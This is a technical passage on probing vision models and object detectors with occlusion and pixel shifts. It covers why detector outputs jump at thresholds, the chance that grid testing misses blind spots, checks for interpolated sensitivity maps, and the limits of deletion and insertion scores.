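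*Bounding The Number of Linear Regions in Local Area for Neural Networks* (2020) bounds the number of linear regions near a particular input. If at most $C$ units can switch within a given radius of the input, there are at most $2^C$ regions within that radius. When $C=0$, the gradient is exact for every change within the radius. When $C=20$, the bound exceeds a million, which is too loose to be useful.

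A ReLU network's gradient is exact only within one linear region, but it can remain a good approximation well beyond that region, even when the regions are tiny. When one unit in millions switches, the slope may hardly change, so a curve made of many short straight pieces can be nearly straight over a long distance. Many transformers have no linear regions because they use smooth functions in place of ReLUs, but their gradients can still be misleading over large changes.

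A more useful test, which works for both kinds of network, is to fade the filling in gradually and plot the score. Ten runs per region are enough, at 10%, 20% and so on up to full opacity. If the model is close to linear over that change, 10% opacity produces about a tenth of the final drop in score.

### Unfamiliar images are rougher

Images with covered regions or pasted objects can be unlike those a network saw in training. This distorts the size of a measured effect, as earlier sections described, and also affects how smoothly the network's response varies with position.

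Azulay and Weiss rated how typical each test image was by comparing its features with those of the ten most similar training images. A one-pixel shift almost never changed the label of the most typical images, but it changed the label of the least typical nearly 30% of the time, even though these were unaltered photographs. The average change in confidence also rose as images became less typical, so the whole difference can't be explained by the fact that typical images tend to produce more confident predictions, which are harder to overturn.

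The size of the embedded picture had a similar effect. Labels changed about 10% of the time when the picture nearly filled the frame, and about 30% of the time in the more modern networks when it was 100 pixels wide. Training on shrunken and shifted pictures helped mainly with pictures altered the same way.

A tester who pastes small objects onto plain backgrounds is therefore likely to measure a rougher response than the model has on ordinary photographs. That makes the map harder to interpolate and may exaggerate how erratic the model is in use. Shifting some unaltered photographs by a few pixels gives a baseline. If the model's response to these shifts is much smoother, the roughness comes largely from the test images.

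### How a small change loses a box

Detectors also add abrupt steps. A detector usually produces several overlapping boxes for each object, and a procedure called non-maximum suppression removes the duplicates. *Learning non-maximum suppression* (2017) describes the usual version, which keeps the highest-scoring box, rejects every box that overlaps it by more than a threshold, and repeats this with the remaining boxes. According to *FeatureNMS* (2020), a common threshold is an IoU of 0.5.

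Suppose two people stand close together and their boxes are equally tall and 100 pixels wide. If the boxes are offset horizontally by 34 pixels, their IoU is 0.49 and the software keeps both. At 33 pixels, the IoU is 0.504 and the software deletes the box with the lower score, even though that score may be 0.9 in both cases.

The cut-off for reporting a detection works the same way. With a cut-off of 0.4, the detector reports a box that scores 0.41 but not one that scores 0.39. A tiny change in scores can also change which of two duplicate boxes the detector keeps. If it switches to one that fits the object badly, the detection counts as an error.

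*Shift Equivariance in Object Detection* measured the combined effect of these steps and aliasing. The study placed each COCO image at four positions one pixel apart on a black frame. It then searched for the set of positions, one per image, that gave the highest AP at an IoU threshold of 0.5, and the set that gave the lowest. The gap between the two scores was 5.1 points for RetinaNet, 6.4 for Faster R-CNN and 8.1 for CenterNet. In one photograph, the predicted label for the same animal changed from elephant to cow between positions. With shifts of up to 15 pixels, RetinaNet's gap on 100 images reached 21.5 points.

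These gaps are extremes, because the search could pick a different shift for every image. If every image were given the same one-pixel shift, most of the gains and losses would cancel out. An error map averaged over thousands of images can therefore be smooth even though the model's response to each image is not.

Duplicate removal can't be the only cause, because CenterNet had the largest gap even though it keeps local peaks in a score map instead of using the overlap rule. The coarse output grid was not the main cause either, since raising CenterNet's output to full input resolution reduced its gap only from 8.1 to 7.6 points. Blurring before strided layers helped more, cutting Faster R-CNN's gap from 6.4 to 4.6 points. The study also reports a drop from 5.1 to 3.4 points for RetinaNet, but the best and worst scores printed beside that figure are 7.2 points apart, so one of the numbers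 must be wrong.

A tester can avoid the artificial jumps by mapping a quantity that changes gradually, such as the highest product of score and IoU among all the boxes for an object, taken before the cut-off and the removal of duplicates. This map is easier to interpolate, but it hides failures caused by those later stages, so the tester also needs the map of final detections. For example, if the software deletes a crossing pedestrian's box as a duplicate, the first map would still show a high value for that pedestrian.

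### What a grid of tests can miss

Suppose that a model fails whenever the object's centre lies in a certain square, $w$ pixels wide, and that the tester tries positions on a square grid with stride $s$. If $w$ is smaller than $s$ and the blind spot could be anywhere, a column of the grid passes through it with probability $w/s$, and so does a row. The chance that a tested position falls inside is

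$$\left(\frac{w}{s}\right)^2$$

A tester using a stride of 32 pixels has a 6.25% chance of finding an 8-pixel blind spot. The chance rises to 25% ($w/s$, for width $w$ and stride $s$) if the blind spot is a band of the same width that runs across the whole frame.

The grid gives a stronger guarantee if the response changes by at most $L$ for each pixel of movement. The point furthest from any tested position is the centre of a grid cell, at a distance of $s/\sqrt2$. Filling in the nearest value is then wrong by at most

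$$\frac{L\,s}{\sqrt2}$$

The table applies both formulas to a 224-pixel frame, with $L$ equal to one percentage point of confidence per pixel.

| Stride | Runs | Chance of hitting an 8-pixel blind spot | Largest possible error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 32 pixels | 49 | 6.25% | 23 points |
| 16 pixels | 196 | 25% | 11 points |
| 8 pixels | 784 | 100% | 6 points |

Testers rarely know $L$. The steepest change between tested positions gives only a lower limit on $L$, because the response may rise and fall again in between. In principle, a tester can calculate an upper limit from the network's weights, but for deep networks the result is usually far too large to help.

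A network that responds smoothly to small changes in pixel values may not respond smoothly to movement. When a sharp black-and-white edge moves by one pixel, the pixels along it change from black to white, which is the largest change possible. If a one-pixel shift can change the confidence by 30 points, the bound at a stride of 8 is 170 points, which is uninformative because confidence only ranges from 0 to 100. A map of right and wrong answers jumps at the edge of every blind spot, so it has no useful $L$.

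For an error map, the tester can improve the odds of hitting a blind spot without running more tests by shifting the grid by a random amount for each image. If the blind spot is in the same place every time, the chance that 50 such grids with a stride of 32 all miss it is $(15/16)^{50}$, or about 4%. But on average only about three of the 50 images would have a test inside the blind spot, and three failures could easily be mistaken for ordinary errors. To recognize the pattern, the tester would need to pool results from nearby positions or test more images.

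### Checking an estimated map

None of these failures is visible in a finished map, so the tester has to look for them with additional runs. The following checks test assumptions in order of the work required, from least to most.

1. Choose two or three small windows and test every pixel in them. Myburgh and colleagues used 441 one-pixel shifts for their digits, and a window of that size is affordable for most models. The results show how much the response varies over 1, 2 or 4 pixels. If it varies by 20 points within a single stride, no interpolation between grid points can be reliable to 5 points.

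2. Set aside a fifth of the measured positions at random before fitting the map, and predict them. A convenient score is $1-\sum(f-\hat f)^2/\sum(f-\bar f)^2$, where $f$ is the measured response, $\hat f$ the prediction and $\bar f$ the average response. It is 1 for perfect predictions and 0 for a map no better than the average. Nearest-value filling should serve as a second baseline, because a Gaussian process that can't beat it isn't worth the trouble.

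3. Set aside whole blocks as well. Squares 50 pixels wide and 8 pixels apart share 84% of their area, so a neighbour almost gives away the value of a single missing position. If an adaptive search chose the positions, most of them also lie near the peak, and a random sample tests the map mainly there. Predicting an empty block shows how far the map holds up where measurements are sparse.

4. Halve the stride over part of the frame and compare the new measurements with what the coarse map predicted. Three quarters of the positions on the finer grid are new. With a vision transformer, the tester should also move the grid by a few pixels, because going from steps of 32 to steps of 16 leaves every position at the same offset from 16-pixel patches.

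5. Cover pairs of regions and compute $S(u,v)-S(u)-S(v)$, where $S(u,v)$ is the drop when both are covered. The result is zero if the effects are additive. For the two interchangeable ears it is 1, and if the model needs both ears it is −1. Some of the pairs should combine regions with low values of their own, since duplicated evidence hides there.

6. Repeat a sample of the measurements with another filling. A map can predict held-out grey squares perfectly and still describe only the model's response to grey squares.

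If the fifth check finds no interaction in 200 random pairs of positions, the tester can be 95% confident that fewer than about 1.5% of all pairs interact. A fine grid of 7,744 positions has about 30 million pairs, so up to about 450,000 could still interact.

Each held-out test either passes or fails, so even a perfect map of error rates can't predict every result exactly. To check the map, the tester should group held-out tests by predicted error rate and compare each group's predicted rate with the share of its tests that failed.

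### What deletion and insertion scores measure

Published comparisons of sensitivity maps seldom report errors at held-out positions. They usually report deletion and insertion scores instead. If an image has $n$ regions and $x^{(k)}$ is the image with the $k$ highest-ranked ones covered, the deletion score (lower is better) is roughly the model's average confidence

$$D=\frac{1}{n+1}\sum_{k=0}^{n}f\big(x^{(k)}\big)$$

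In an image with the two interchangeable ears and two irrelevant background regions, a map that ranks the ears first produces the confidences 1, 1, 0, 0, 0, and $D$ is 0.4. A map that ranks the background first produces 1, 1, 1, 1, 0, and $D$ is 0.8. Ordinary occlusion gives all four regions a value of zero, so its deletion score depends on how the software breaks ties. Deletion here penalizes occlusion for missing the joint effect, although each occlusion value is correct.

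Both scores depend only on the ranking, so a map can do well on them and still be useless for predicting how far confidence will fall.

The deletion score also depends on what covers the deleted regions. After a few steps the image is a patchwork unlike anything in the network's training data, and confidence may collapse for that reason alone, as it did when Jain and colleagues blacked out the least relevant squares first. Testers can estimate this effect by covering the regions in random order. The gap between the resulting confidence curve and the map's curve is more informative than the score alone.

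### Local and smooth surrogates on the same model

No published study seems to fit a local linear surrogate and a smooth interpolation to the same vision model and compare their predictions at held-out positions. The closest available comparison is between LIME and RISE. Bhattacharya and colleagues report deletion scores of 0.335 for LIME and 0.323 for RISE on ResNet-101, and 0.340 and 0.332 on a vision transformer. Lower scores are better, so RISE is slightly ahead on both models, as it was in its developers' own tests. But RISE averages over random masks instead of interpolating between measured positions.

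One reason for the gap may be that the two approaches predict different things. A Gaussian process fitted to single squares estimates the effect of covering a square at any position, but it can't estimate the effect of covering two squares at once unless the tester assumes their effects add. LIME estimates the effect of covering any combination of its fixed regions, but not of a square that straddles two of them.

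A fair comparison would give both methods the same number of runs and the same filling, then test each on both tasks. LIME could predict the effect of the straddling square by adding up its weights in proportion to the area covered, and the Gaussian process could predict the effect of a pair by adding the two single effects. The results would show whether assuming smoothness or additivity leads to larger errors on a given model.
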